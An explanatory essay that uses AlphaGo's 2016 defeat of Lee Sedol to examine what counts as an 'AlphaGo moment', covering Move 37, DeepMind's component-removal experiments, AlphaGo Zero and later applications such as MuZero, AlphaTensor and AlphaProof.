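# The AlphaGo moment as a test of whether a new reasoning method is a real advance in AI

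## What happened in Seoul and what people mean by an AlphaGo moment

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence (AI) company owned by Google. In March 2016 in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one. Researchers and journalists have since asked whether new AI methods have had their "AlphaGo moment", meaning a result that people take as proof that a method is a real advance. People who invoke the match find different things remarkable about it, so they may differ on which results would count.

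### Why Go was hard for computers

Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago, and its rules are short. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to capture the other's stones or surround empty space to make territory. These rules allow about 10¹⁷⁰ positions. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote in the announcement *AlphaGo* (2016) that this is more than a googol (10¹⁰⁰) times the number in chess.

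The oldest way to program a board game is to build a tree of possible moves. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each reply branches again until every line of play reaches the end of a game. The program then works backwards to find the move with the best guaranteed outcome. A computer can finish this tree for noughts and crosses, but the tree for chess is too large to finish. Chess programmers instead had their programs search some way ahead and score the positions they reached with a formula that experts had written by hand. IBM's Deep Blue used this method to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

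The compromise failed in Go because there were too many moves to look far ahead and nobody could write the formula. The mathematician I. J. Good anticipated this in 1965, when he wrote that the principles of good Go are "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess" and depend more on judgement. Half a century later, the best programs still played like amateurs and beat top professionals only with a head start of four or five stones.

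### How AlphaGo chose its moves, and how reasoning models compare

AlphaGo still used tree search, which means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing an action, but it learned how to judge moves and positions. David Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, a more technical post of the same day, describe two neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable connections that training tunes to fit examples. One network, the policy, gives each possible next move a probability, so that the search can ignore most branches. The other, the value network, produces a value estimate, a learned guess at how likely a position is to lead to a win, so that the search can stop long before the end of the game. The program plays out many continuations from the current position, using the policy to propose moves and the value network to score the resulting positions, and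 then picks the move that has done best in these trials.

DeepMind trained the policy in two stages. The policy first learned to imitate human experts, using 30 million moves from their games. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. In this stage, called self-play, the program played against versions of itself and was rewarded for winning. The value network also learned from these games. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Silver says he regards self-play as a creative process because the program keeps trying small variations and retains those that work against its current self. He says millions of these "micro discoveries" can build on one another to produce an idea that no human player has had.

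Language models now go through a similar pair of stages. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of human text, which produces a base model. A base model is already a policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible next word. Many developers then add reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards the model when its worked answer passes an automatic check. A program called the verifier does the checking, for example by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known solution. A reasoning model is a language model that has had this training and writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In a passage reprinted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, described reasoning training as the major new stage that developers added to language-model training in 2025. He wrote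 that the models spontaneously learn to break problems into intermediate calculations.

AlphaGo is a tempting precedent for reasoning models because both start by imitating humans and then learn by trial and error. However, the rules of Go determine who won a finished game, so DeepMind had a perfect verifier without having to build one. Mathematics and programming offer something close to that, but most other work that people would like to give a reasoning model does not.

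### The two matches

AlphaGo first beat a professional in private. From 5 to 9 October 2015, it played Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, at DeepMind's London office and won all five games. No program had beaten a professional before on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016, when the journal *Nature* published the method. PBS reported the win as a major coup for machine learning in *Google artificial intelligence beats champion at world's most complicated board game* (2016). Fan had thought such a defeat unthinkable. In remarks on Google Arts & Culture, he recalls that it made him worry about the future of Go, although he later saw it as the start of a new era.

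Not everyone thought the matter was settled. Fan was a 2-dan professional on a scale that runs to 9, while Lee was a 9-dan whom many regarded as the best player of the past decade. Jonathan Schaeffer, a Canadian AI specialist, compared AlphaGo to an inexperienced child prodigy and said the real achievement would be a match against a top player. Lee expected to win in a landslide.

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five games between 9 and 15 March 2016 for a prize of one million US dollars. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three one-minute overtime periods. AlphaGo won the first three games and the match. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, his diary of the week, Hassabis (2016) reports that commentators credited Lee's win in game four to a brilliant move 78, which AlphaGo followed with a mistake. AlphaGo made what looked like another mistake early in game five, which stayed close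 until Lee resigned after 280 moves.

The most famous move of the week was move 37 of game two, on 10 March. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Go teachers recommend playing it on the third or fourth line from the edge, because a higher one tends to give the opponent too much territory underneath. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Silver, who was in Seoul, remembers players thinking that the operator had put AlphaGo's stone in the wrong spot. According to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), a paper on how meanings change, the professional commentators were audibly confused, and Fan Hui said, "It's not a human move." DeepMind's staff were also puzzled. Marc Lanctot, who watched from the London office, told Dharna and colleagues that the staff member narrating the game there paused in surprise, and that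 the room spent the next hour or two debating AlphaGo's plan.

Accounts differ on how much the famous Move 37 contributed to AlphaGo's win. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), an essay published ten years to the day after the game, describes the move as decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Commentary from the time was more mixed. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, called Lee's reply exquisite and thought that control changed hands several times before the endgame. Yoo Changhyuk, a 9-dan, blamed the defeat on Lee's mistakes in overtime. Much later, a commenter on the LessWrong forum reported in *what was so great about move 37* that KataGo, a strong, publicly available Go program, shows no change in the odds of winning after the move and rates Lee's reply as the best available.

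That is one person's informal check, and it diminishes the move less than it seems to. A strong program's estimate of a position is already based on the assumption that good moves will follow, so an excellent move usually doesn't change the estimate and only a mistake does. The check is evidence against the legend that a single stone won the game, but professionals still mistook a sound move for a blunder.

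### Four meanings of the phrase

For many people, the AlphaGo moment is the public defeat of the best humans. Schaeffer had this in mind when he held back his praise until AlphaGo faced a top player, and Google, in its report on the match, called the victory over Lee a major milestone for AI. Publicity is part of this meaning, since the Fan Hui match had already shown that a program could beat a professional, yet few people outside Go and AI remember it. It is uncertain how many people watched the Seoul match. In the anniversary essay, Hassabis writes that over 200 million did. According to Google's 2016 report, tens of millions watched live streams in China, and 200 million was the number of page views for a hashtag on the social network Sina Weibo. Hassabis may have misremembered that figure.

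"The best humans" is also imprecise. Lee was not the top-ranked player in March 2016. Ke Jie of China had held first place in one widely cited ranking since late 2014, and AlphaGo beat him 3–0 in May 2017. Strictly speaking, AlphaGo had not beaten the best humans until that match, but Hassabis does not mention it in his essay, and people had already drawn their conclusion from Seoul a year earlier.

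Karpathy focuses on the move rather than the score. In a January 2025 post, he defined "Move 37" as the point at which an AI trained by reinforcement learning discovers actions that are "new, surprising, and secretly brilliant even to expert humans". An AlphaGo moment in this sense is an original act that experts at first misjudge. It doesn't require an opponent or an audience, and it can be a line in a mathematical proof as well as a move in Go.

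The word "secretly" makes the definition hard to meet, because an act does not qualify if experts can see its merit at once. So nobody can recognise a Move 37 with confidence when it happens, and someone has to judge later that the odd-looking action was good. Surprise alone is weak evidence of merit, because a random move can also unsettle a champion, as the LessWrong commenter points out. The usual example is Kasparov's matches with Deep Blue. Rarity is also weak evidence, since Google put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000 and gave the same figure for Lee's own move 78.

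Karpathy also includes a cause in his definition, because he holds that only large-scale reinforcement learning, not imitation of experts, can produce such moves. This may be true, but it is a claim about how AI systems learn, and a definition cannot establish it. To find out whether reasoning training yields original ideas, one has to identify the ideas on their merits before asking where they came from.

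Hassabis often stresses the timing instead. He wrote in his match diary that AlphaGo's win came "a decade earlier than many predicted", and he opens the anniversary essay with the same point. In this sense, an AlphaGo moment is a milestone that a program reaches well before experts expected. This depends as much on the experts' forecasts as on the program, because if they had predicted better in 2014, the same win would not have been a surprise.

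The last meaning matters most to researchers. In January 2016, before the Lee match, Silver and Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo was most significant for using general machine learning techniques instead of hand-written rules. They hoped to extend those techniques to climate modelling and disease analysis. Ten years later, Hassabis praises AlphaGo for going "beyond mimicking human experts" and presents DeepMind's later work in biology and mathematics as building on it. On this view, an AlphaGo moment occurs when a method surpasses the human examples it started from and then works on other problems. No match can show whether a method will work elsewhere. In its report, Google could say only that the result boded well for other fields, and added that a machine able to perform the full range of human intellectual tasks was still a long way off.

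### Where the meanings come apart

In Seoul all four arrived within a week or seemed to, which is why a single phrase can cover them. Other cases separate them.

Deep Blue is the clearest example of a program that beat the best human in public but that few people credit with a method that went on to work elsewhere. Kasparov won their first match, in February 1996, by 4–2, but lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½, the first time a reigning world chess champion had lost a match to a computer under tournament conditions. As a public defeat of the best human, it was at least equal to AlphaGo's win in Seoul. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, compared with about 60,000 for AlphaGo, and relied on chess knowledge that people had written in by hand. To turn it into a Go program, IBM's engineers would have needed a formula for judging Go positions, which no Go player could supply.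 *Learning to Play* (2026), a history of game-playing programs, traces the field from heuristic planning to adaptive sampling, deep learning and then self-play. Deep Blue was perhaps the finest product of heuristic planning, and AlphaGo drew on all three later developments.

A method can also go beyond human examples without beating a famous player. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, from random play with no human games. Silver describes watching it rediscover, over 40 days of training, the standard corner sequences that human players had refined over centuries, then drop some of them in favour of its own. Professionals now study these new sequences. The public remembers the Lee match, but AlphaGo Zero is stronger evidence that a program can do without human teachers, because the original AlphaGo began by copying experts.

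A program can also do something original without an audience and without overturning a forecast. Dharna and colleagues describe M-FOS, a small research system from 2022 whose programs learned by playing simple games against the same opponent repeatedly. They arrived at a form of extortion, a way of playing that steers the other side's choices to one's own advantage. Human theorists had identified the strategy only about a decade before. M-FOS had no prior knowledge of it, so the episode counts as a rediscovery only because the theorists got there first. If M-FOS had been first, the discovery would have been a machine's, though hardly anyone outside the field would have heard of it.

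In 2017 the program Libratus beat leading professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em, partly by making enormous bets into small pots. Strong players had neglected such bets because they associated them with bad players. Noam Brown, who led the project, says the bets have since become much more common in high-stakes games. Libratus won publicly and showed that experts had misjudged an idea, and it shocked the poker world as much as AlphaGo had shocked the Go world. But hardly anyone asks whether a new AI method will have its Libratus moment. AlphaGo became the landmark partly because Go had been known for longer as the game computers could not play, and not only because of the merits of the programs.

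### Hassabis's stricter standard

Hassabis does not think that Move 37 reached the highest form of creativity. In the anniversary essay he calls it a glimpse of AI's potential and says that a truly inventive system would have to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. He sets a similar bar in an interview with CMSWire, where he says that an AI with the full range of human abilities would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture as well as solve one. He is less strict elsewhere in the essay, where he says that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that searches for better algorithms, had its own "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices.

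The higher bar, inventing a new game, differs in kind from the lower one. Move 37 answered a problem that people had already set, under rules that determine who wins, and a computer can likewise check a new way to multiply matrices. The inventor of a game has to decide what would be worth playing, and no verifier can score depth or elegance, so reinforcement learning has no obvious reward to work with. Go earned its reputation because people kept finding more in it for over two thousand years. If a machine invented a game tomorrow, players would have to study it for a good while before anyone could say whether it met Hassabis's standard.

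## Experiments on the Go programs: which parts produced the strength

A match tests a whole program, so the win in Seoul could not show whether AlphaGo owed its strength to imitation, trial and error, lookahead or Google's computers. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports how much weaker AlphaGo became when DeepMind's researchers removed parts of it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports their experiments on its successor, AlphaGo Zero. In the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, self-play accounted for only about half of the lead over earlier Go programs, although AlphaGo's admirers tend to credit self-play for its strength.

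### Learning from human games

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. AlphaGo relied on its policy to pick out the few moves worth considering. The policy first learned to imitate 30 million human moves from 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server, where people play online. The players had KGS ranks between 6 and 9 dan, so most of them were strong amateurs. This training took three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). The most accurate version predicted 57% of the moves in positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group.

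DeepMind played Fan Hui with a less accurate network because its most accurate one was too slow. The slower network averaged its output over eight rotations and reflections of the board and took about 55 milliseconds per position, against 5 for the match network. It won 69% of its games against the match network when both chose moves without looking ahead. When both were used inside AlphaGo's search, it won 5%, because the search could examine far fewer positions with it.

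### What self-play added to the policy

In the self-play stage, which took a day, a copy of the imitation policy played 1.28 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training raised the probability of every move the policy had made in a game it won, and lowered the probability of every move it had made in a game it lost. This is crude, since winners also make bad moves, but over that many games good moves appear in wins more often than bad ones do.

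The usual measure of the improvement is a pair of results against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ranked as a 2-dan amateur on KGS. The self-play policy won 85% of its games against Pachi without any lookahead. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, an essay based on a lecture at Cornell University, gives 11% as the score of AlphaGo's own imitation policy, which would make the gain very large, but Silver and colleagues report that figure for an earlier network that other work had trained on human moves. AlphaGo's imitation policy won 55% of its games against Pachi, with Pachi running 400,000 simulated games per move instead of the 100,000 it ran against the self-play policy.

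In a fairer test, the two policies also played each other, and the self-play policy won more than 80% of the games. On KGS, a player who beats an opponent in about 79% of games is roughly one amateur rank stronger, so a day of self-play improved the policy by a little over one rank. That is a solid gain, but it would not by itself have taken an amateur program to Lee Sedol's level.

### Learning to judge positions

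DeepMind also used the self-play policy to train the value network. The team first trained this network on complete human games, and it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network could match a position to its game and output that game's result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

To fix this, DeepMind generated 30 million new games and took only one position from each. The imitation policy played the opening moves, the computer then made one legal move at random to produce more varied positions, and the self-play policy finished the game. The value network learned to predict the winner from the position just after the random move. Its error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as on its training data. A single estimate from the value network was nearly as accurate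 as having the self-play policy play out the position many times and counting the wins, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

### How the search chooses a move

AlphaGo combined these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that the best Go programs already used. The search runs many trials, each of which starts from the current position and follows the most promising move at every step until it reaches an unexplored position. AlphaGo scores that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, which is a very fast game played to the end between two copies of a small, weak policy. It then adds the score to the record of every move on the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most trials rather than the one with the highest average, because a few lucky trials can produce a high average.

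The most promising move at each step is the one with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √T ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the trials that have used the move so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The rest of the formula is a bonus. P is the move's prior probability, which the policy assigns before any search. N is the number of trials that have used the move, T is the number of trials for all moves in that position, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5. The bonus is large for moves with a high P and shrinks as the search tries them, so the choice eventually depends on Q. Because T keeps growing, the bonus of an untried move slowly rises until the search tries it.

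Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when the imitation policy supplied the prior probabilities than when the self-play policy did, even though the self-play policy was the stronger player. They presume this is because humans choose among a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. They report no experiment that tests this, but it fits the formula. If a policy puts nearly all its probability on one move, the other moves get tiny bonuses and the search rarely looks at them. Experiments on reasoning training show a similar loss of variety.

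The finished AlphaGo used the self-play policy only indirectly, through a value network trained on that policy's games, and never to suggest moves.

### How search can pick a move that the policy almost rules out

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a position has only two legal moves. The usual move has a prior probability of 0.9999 and an average result of 0.075, which means winning about 54% of the time. The odd move has a prior of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The search has not tried it, so its average starts at 0, as if the game were even.

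After 10,000 trials, all of them on the usual move, √T is 100. The usual move has a bonus of 0.05 and a score of 0.125. The odd move's score is only its bonus, 5 × 0.0001 × 100, which is also 0.05. After 40,000 trials, √T is 200. The usual move's bonus has fallen to 0.025, so its score is 0.1. The odd move's bonus has risen to 0.1 as well, and the search tries it for the first time.

Suppose this trial gives a result of 0.2, or a 60% chance of winning. The odd move's bonus halves to 0.05, because N is now 1, but its score is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, far above the usual move's 0.1, so the search tries it again. If later trials confirm the result, the odd move keeps the higher score even after its bonus has almost disappeared. After about 40,000 more trials, it has had more trials than the usual move, and AlphaGo would play it. If the first trial had given −0.1 instead, the odd move's score would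 have dropped to −0.05, and the search would have spent no more trials on it until it had run about half a million.

These totals illustrate the separate roles of the policy, the value estimates and the rollouts. They are not predictions for AlphaGo's real search, which has hundreds of moves to consider and rescales the policy's probabilities before using them as priors. The policy's prior determines how soon a move is first tried. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, the unusual move would have been tried only after about 2.4 million trials, and in a timed game it might never have been tried at all. Once the search has tried a move, only the value estimates and the rollouts can keep it in contention.

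### What the 1-in-10,000 figure measures

The odd move's prior in the example is Google's figure for the chance that a human would play Move 37. Dean explains that this figure comes from the imitation policy, which estimates how likely a strong human is to make each move. It does not measure the move's quality or the chance that AlphaGo would play it. The "human" is also a weaker player than the legend implies, since the policy that DeepMind described in 2016 had learned mainly from strong amateurs playing on a website.

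Probabilities this small are common in Go. If 200 of the 250 legal moves in a position have a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, a human who plays exactly as the policy predicts will still choose one of those 200 about once in every 50 such positions.

The figure is more useful as evidence about AlphaGo. The imitation policy gave Move 37 a very low probability, so the search must have chosen it because the value network, the rollouts or both rated the resulting positions highly. If the value network was responsible, the move owed something to self-play, as Karpathy's account requires. But the rollouts used a policy learned from human games, and looking ahead can reveal a move's merits even without self-play. Rerunning the search from that position without the value network could separate these explanations, but neither of DeepMind's papers reports such a test.

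### Removing one part at a time

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind did run that kind of test on whole games. They held a tournament between AlphaGo, versions of it with parts missing, and other Go programs, with about five seconds per move. They reported the results as Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins, and a player rated 230 points higher should win 79% of games.

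| Version of AlphaGo on one machine | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete: policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Value network and search only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, with no search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts and search only | 1,457 |

The versions without the policy network took their prior probabilities from a much simpler policy that recognises small patterns of stones. Even so, removing the policy network weakened the program by 813 points, more than removing any other single part. Removing the value network weakened it by only 474 points, although that network was more novel. Rollouts could partly replace it because they also estimate who will win. But rollouts and the value network make different mistakes, and the complete program beat the versions that used only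 one of them in at least 95% of games.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much of AlphaGo's strength came from self-play. The policy network and the rollouts had both learned from human games, so the version without the value network used no self-play. It rated 487 points above Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program, which rated 1,929. Adding the value network raised the rating by another 474 points. By this estimate, about half of AlphaGo's lead came from better imitation combined with search, and the other half from self-play. The split is not exact, because each part's contribution depends on which others are present. For example, the value network added 620 points when the policy network was missing. AlphaGo also ran on GPUs, which Crazy Stone did not use.

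The half that came from self-play still separated a very strong amateur program from a professional one. DeepMind anchored its Elo scale to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908. Without self-play, single-machine AlphaGo would have been nearly 500 points below him, which under the Elo formula means about a 6% chance of winning any one game against him.

Hardware also mattered. With one GPU instead of eight, AlphaGo's rating fell to 2,181, about the same as without rollouts. Spreading the search over many machines with 176 GPUs, as DeepMind did for the Fan Hui match, raised the rating to 3,140, but increasing to 280 GPUs added only 28 points. Thinking time may have had a similar effect. Fan Hui and AlphaGo also played five informal games at about 30 seconds per move, and Fan won two of them. He had less time too, so this is only weak evidence that the shorter time limit weakened the program more than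 it weakened him.

All these tests used the October 2015 program. The version that beat Lee Sedol five months later was rated 3,739 on the same scale, about 600 points above the version that beat Fan Hui. DeepMind had enlarged the networks and trained them for longer. It had also trained the value network on quick games that AlphaGo played using its search, instead of games played by the self-play policy alone, and repeated this process several times. Silver and colleagues list these changes but do not measure them separately, so self-play may have contributed more than half of the Seoul version's lead.

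### AlphaGo Zero

The component tests could not show whether a program needs human games at all, because every version contained a component that had learned from them. Training AlphaGo Zero from random play tested this directly. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, gave a practical reason for starting this way: human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems.

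AlphaGo Zero has one network, which takes a position and produces both a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. It has no rollouts. In self-play, the program runs a search of 1,600 trials before every move. The share of trials that each move receives makes a better policy than the network's own probabilities, because the search has checked where the moves lead. The network then learns to copy the search. Training adjusts it to reduce this quantity:

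(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the network's estimate of the result and z is the actual result, +1 or −1, so the first term falls as the network gets better at predicting winners. In the second term, p is the network's probability for a move and π is the share of trials that the move received. This term is summed over all moves and is smallest when p and π match. (The full formula also has a small penalty that discourages the network from memorising games.) If the network gives a move a probability of 1% and the search gives it 40% of the trials, training pushes the network's probability towards 40%. The next search starts from these better probabilities and looks further down the promising lines, so it produces a still better policy for the network to copy, and the cycle repeats.

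AlphaGo did not have this loop. Its search could find a good move to which the policy network gave a very low probability, but the network would give that move the same low probability in the next game. In AlphaGo Zero, the network learns to propose the moves that the search found, without searching for them again, so the "micro discoveries" that Silver describes can build on one another.

A program that learns from its own games can also get stuck in its own habits, and AlphaGo Zero had no human games to add variety. DeepMind therefore added randomness to self-play. Random noise made up a quarter of the prior probabilities at the start of each search, so every move had some chance of being tried. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program also chose moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had tried them, instead of always playing the most-tried move. A new version of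 the network took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best version.

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol in Seoul, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours the two programs played a match under the same conditions as the Seoul games, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while its opponent used 48. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners are taught in their first lessons, quite late in its training.

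DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. With search, this version reached a rating of 5,185. Without search, playing the move to which its network gave the highest probability, it rated 3,055. By the Elo formula, this gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network alone was nearly as strong as the full program that beat Fan Hui, which rated 3,144 with search. The 2015 imitation policy rated 1,517 without search. Training had therefore put a great deal of skill into the network, and search during the game still added much more.

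### How much of the 100–0 came from self-play

AlphaGo Zero differed from its opponent in several ways, so the score alone does not show the effect of training without human games. Silver and colleagues ran two further comparisons that help isolate that effect.

"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" compared AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network with one trained to predict human moves. The network trained on human games agreed with professionals more often, on 54.3% of moves against 49.0%. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training, and was also better at predicting which professional would win. The two networks had the same design, so the difference came from how they learned. This is the clearest evidence in either AlphaGo paper that agreeing with experts and playing well are different skills, and that training for the first can limit the second.

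The other comparison tested the network's design. AlphaGo Zero used a newer type of network, with connections that let information skip past layers, and combined the policy and the value estimate in one network. The researchers trained old and new designs on the same self-play games. The newer type added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value estimate added about 600 more. Together, these gains equal most of the 1,446-point gap between the 40-day AlphaGo Zero and the Seoul program. However, the old designs were learning from games that the finished AlphaGo Zero had played. An old network might have improved much more slowly if it had to produce its own games, so one can't credit self-play with only the points that remain after subtracting 1,200.

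AlphaGo Master provides the closest test of how much human games helped as a starting point. It won 60 online games in a row against top professionals in January 2017. Master used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by imitating humans and kept AlphaGo's rollouts and some hand-written descriptions of the board. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. Human games were therefore not necessary, and they may have been a slight handicap. But Master still became far stronger than any human, which is encouraging for reasoning models, which also start from imitation.

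### What the programs received without learning it

The experiments compare ways of building a Go program, so they measure only what each part contributed to playing Go. In 2016 Silver and colleagues argued from precedent that the method would be useful elsewhere. Monte Carlo tree search, the previous breakthrough in computer Go, had later improved programs for planning and scheduling. This precedent gives some reason for optimism, but it concerns an older method.

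Even AlphaGo Zero started with some built-in knowledge, which Silver and colleagues list: the exact rules, a way to score any finished position, a network shaped to fit the grid, and the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent to the original. The rules matter most. In every trial, the program used them to work out what position each move would lead to and, if the game had ended, who had won. Chess has rules of this kind, and DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, went on to play it. A chemist usually has to run a reaction to find out what it will produce, and a search that needs 1,600 trials per decision would be far too slow if each trial took an afternoon in the laboratory. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, had to learn what its actions would lead to.

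## How far AlphaGo's method worked outside Go

After 2016 DeepMind applied AlphaGo's method to other board games, video games, video compression, computer code and mathematical proof, and reported useful results in each. But each task either already resembled a game or had to be turned into one by the researchers. The way they turned tasks into games is the best guide to where else the method might work.

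### AlphaZero and MuZero

In December 2017, two months after publishing AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in nearly the same way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the differences. AlphaZero no longer treated rotated or reflected boards as equivalent, because chess pawns only move forwards. It estimated an expected result instead of a chance of winning, because chess games can end in a draw. It also dropped the 55% test for new networks and updated a single network continually. The settings were the same for all three games, except that the amount of random noise depended on a game's typical number of legal moves.

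Go suited AlphaGo's type of network better than chess did, because the rules of Go are the same everywhere on the board and mostly concern neighbouring points. In chess, each kind of piece moves differently and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program built on hand-written knowledge, after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, by 90 wins to 8.

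Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had little memory and a fixed minute per move, so it could not save time for difficult positions. DeepMind responded a year later in *Science* with a 1,000-game match at tournament time limits, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

AlphaZero's training method was general, but DeepMind used it to train a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

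AlphaZero also needed the exact rules to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removed this requirement. One part of MuZero's network turns the current position into a set of numbers. Another predicts how an action will change those numbers and how many points it will score, and a third produces the policy and the value estimate. The search runs entirely on these predictions. The numbers don't have to describe the board, because the network is trained only to predict points, results and the search's own choices. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari video games.

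Looking ahead helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. Its Atari scores stopped improving at around 100 trials per decision, and it played well even when it followed its policy without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's predictions may have been less accurate in Atari.

MuZero could search without being given the rules, but it still had to play the real game to learn. Its main Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A computer can run that much Atari play cheaply, but nobody can put a factory or a hospital through that much trial and error.

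### Measured gains outside games

MuZero's first practical use was at YouTube. A video encoder decides how heavily to compress each frame. If it uses too much data on a quiet conversation at the start of a clip, less remains for a car chase at the end, so early choices limit later ones, as in a board game. The reward was hard to define because YouTube wanted the best picture quality within a size limit, but a quality score that is excellent for a sports clip may be poor for a static scene.

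Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, solved this by having the program compete against its own earlier results. For each video and size limit, they kept a running average of those results. A new attempt counted as a win if it beat the average and as a loss if it fell short, and keeping to the size limit took priority over quality. The average rose as the program improved, so the program had an opponent of about equal strength even though the task has only one player.

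In tests on 3,062 five-second video clips, the program's files were 6.28% smaller on average than the standard software's at the same quality. Google DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports a reduction of about 4% on the part of YouTube's live traffic where the company used the program. Dean reports a gain of similar size when DeepMind applied the approach to memory allocation on computer chips.

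AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, using fewer multiplications. DeepMind turned the problem into a game played on a three-dimensional table of numbers. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the table and corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when every entry is zero. The sequence of moves gives a correct algorithm, so a shorter game gives an algorithm with fewer multiplications. The school method for two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and the best known general method at the time took 49. AlphaTensor found one with 47, but it works only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0. When DeepMind rewarded speed on particular chips instead, AlphaTensor found algorithms that multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual ones. Within days of publication, two mathematicians in Linz improved on another of its results,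 reducing the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices from 96 to 95.

AlphaDev (2023) built short sorting routines one machine instruction at a time and was rewarded for making them correct and fast. The new routines were up to 70% faster on very short lists but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. Programmers added them to a widely used C++ library. Dean puts the gains from AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and similar projects at 5–30%, a narrower range than AlphaDev's own results.

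These gains are modest next to a 100–0 score, but engineers had been refining sorting and video compression for decades, and a 4% saving is valuable at YouTube's scale. We can't tell from these results how often the method fails, because DeepMind chose the problems and had little reason to publish failures.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's most famous scientific program, does not belong on this list because it has no self-play, no reward for winning and no tree search. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and it earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It learned mainly by imitation, from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories. AlphaGo's method would have been hard to use because checking a single proposed shape can take months of laboratory work. Dean also excludes AlphaEvolve,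 which Hassabis credits with a "Move 37 moment". Both programs show DeepMind's skill, but neither is evidence that AlphaGo's method works outside Go.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof follows AlphaGo's method more closely. It writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* describes it as a language model combined with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning. The model proposes the next step of a proof, and a value network helps select which partial proofs to search further. AlphaProof learns from the proofs that Lean verifies.

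Mathematicians have written few problems in Lean, so DeepMind had to produce its own training material. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language, and AlphaProof trained on about 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslated problems could still be used for training, because most were precise statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. For very hard problems, AlphaProof generated variants and trained on them before trying again.

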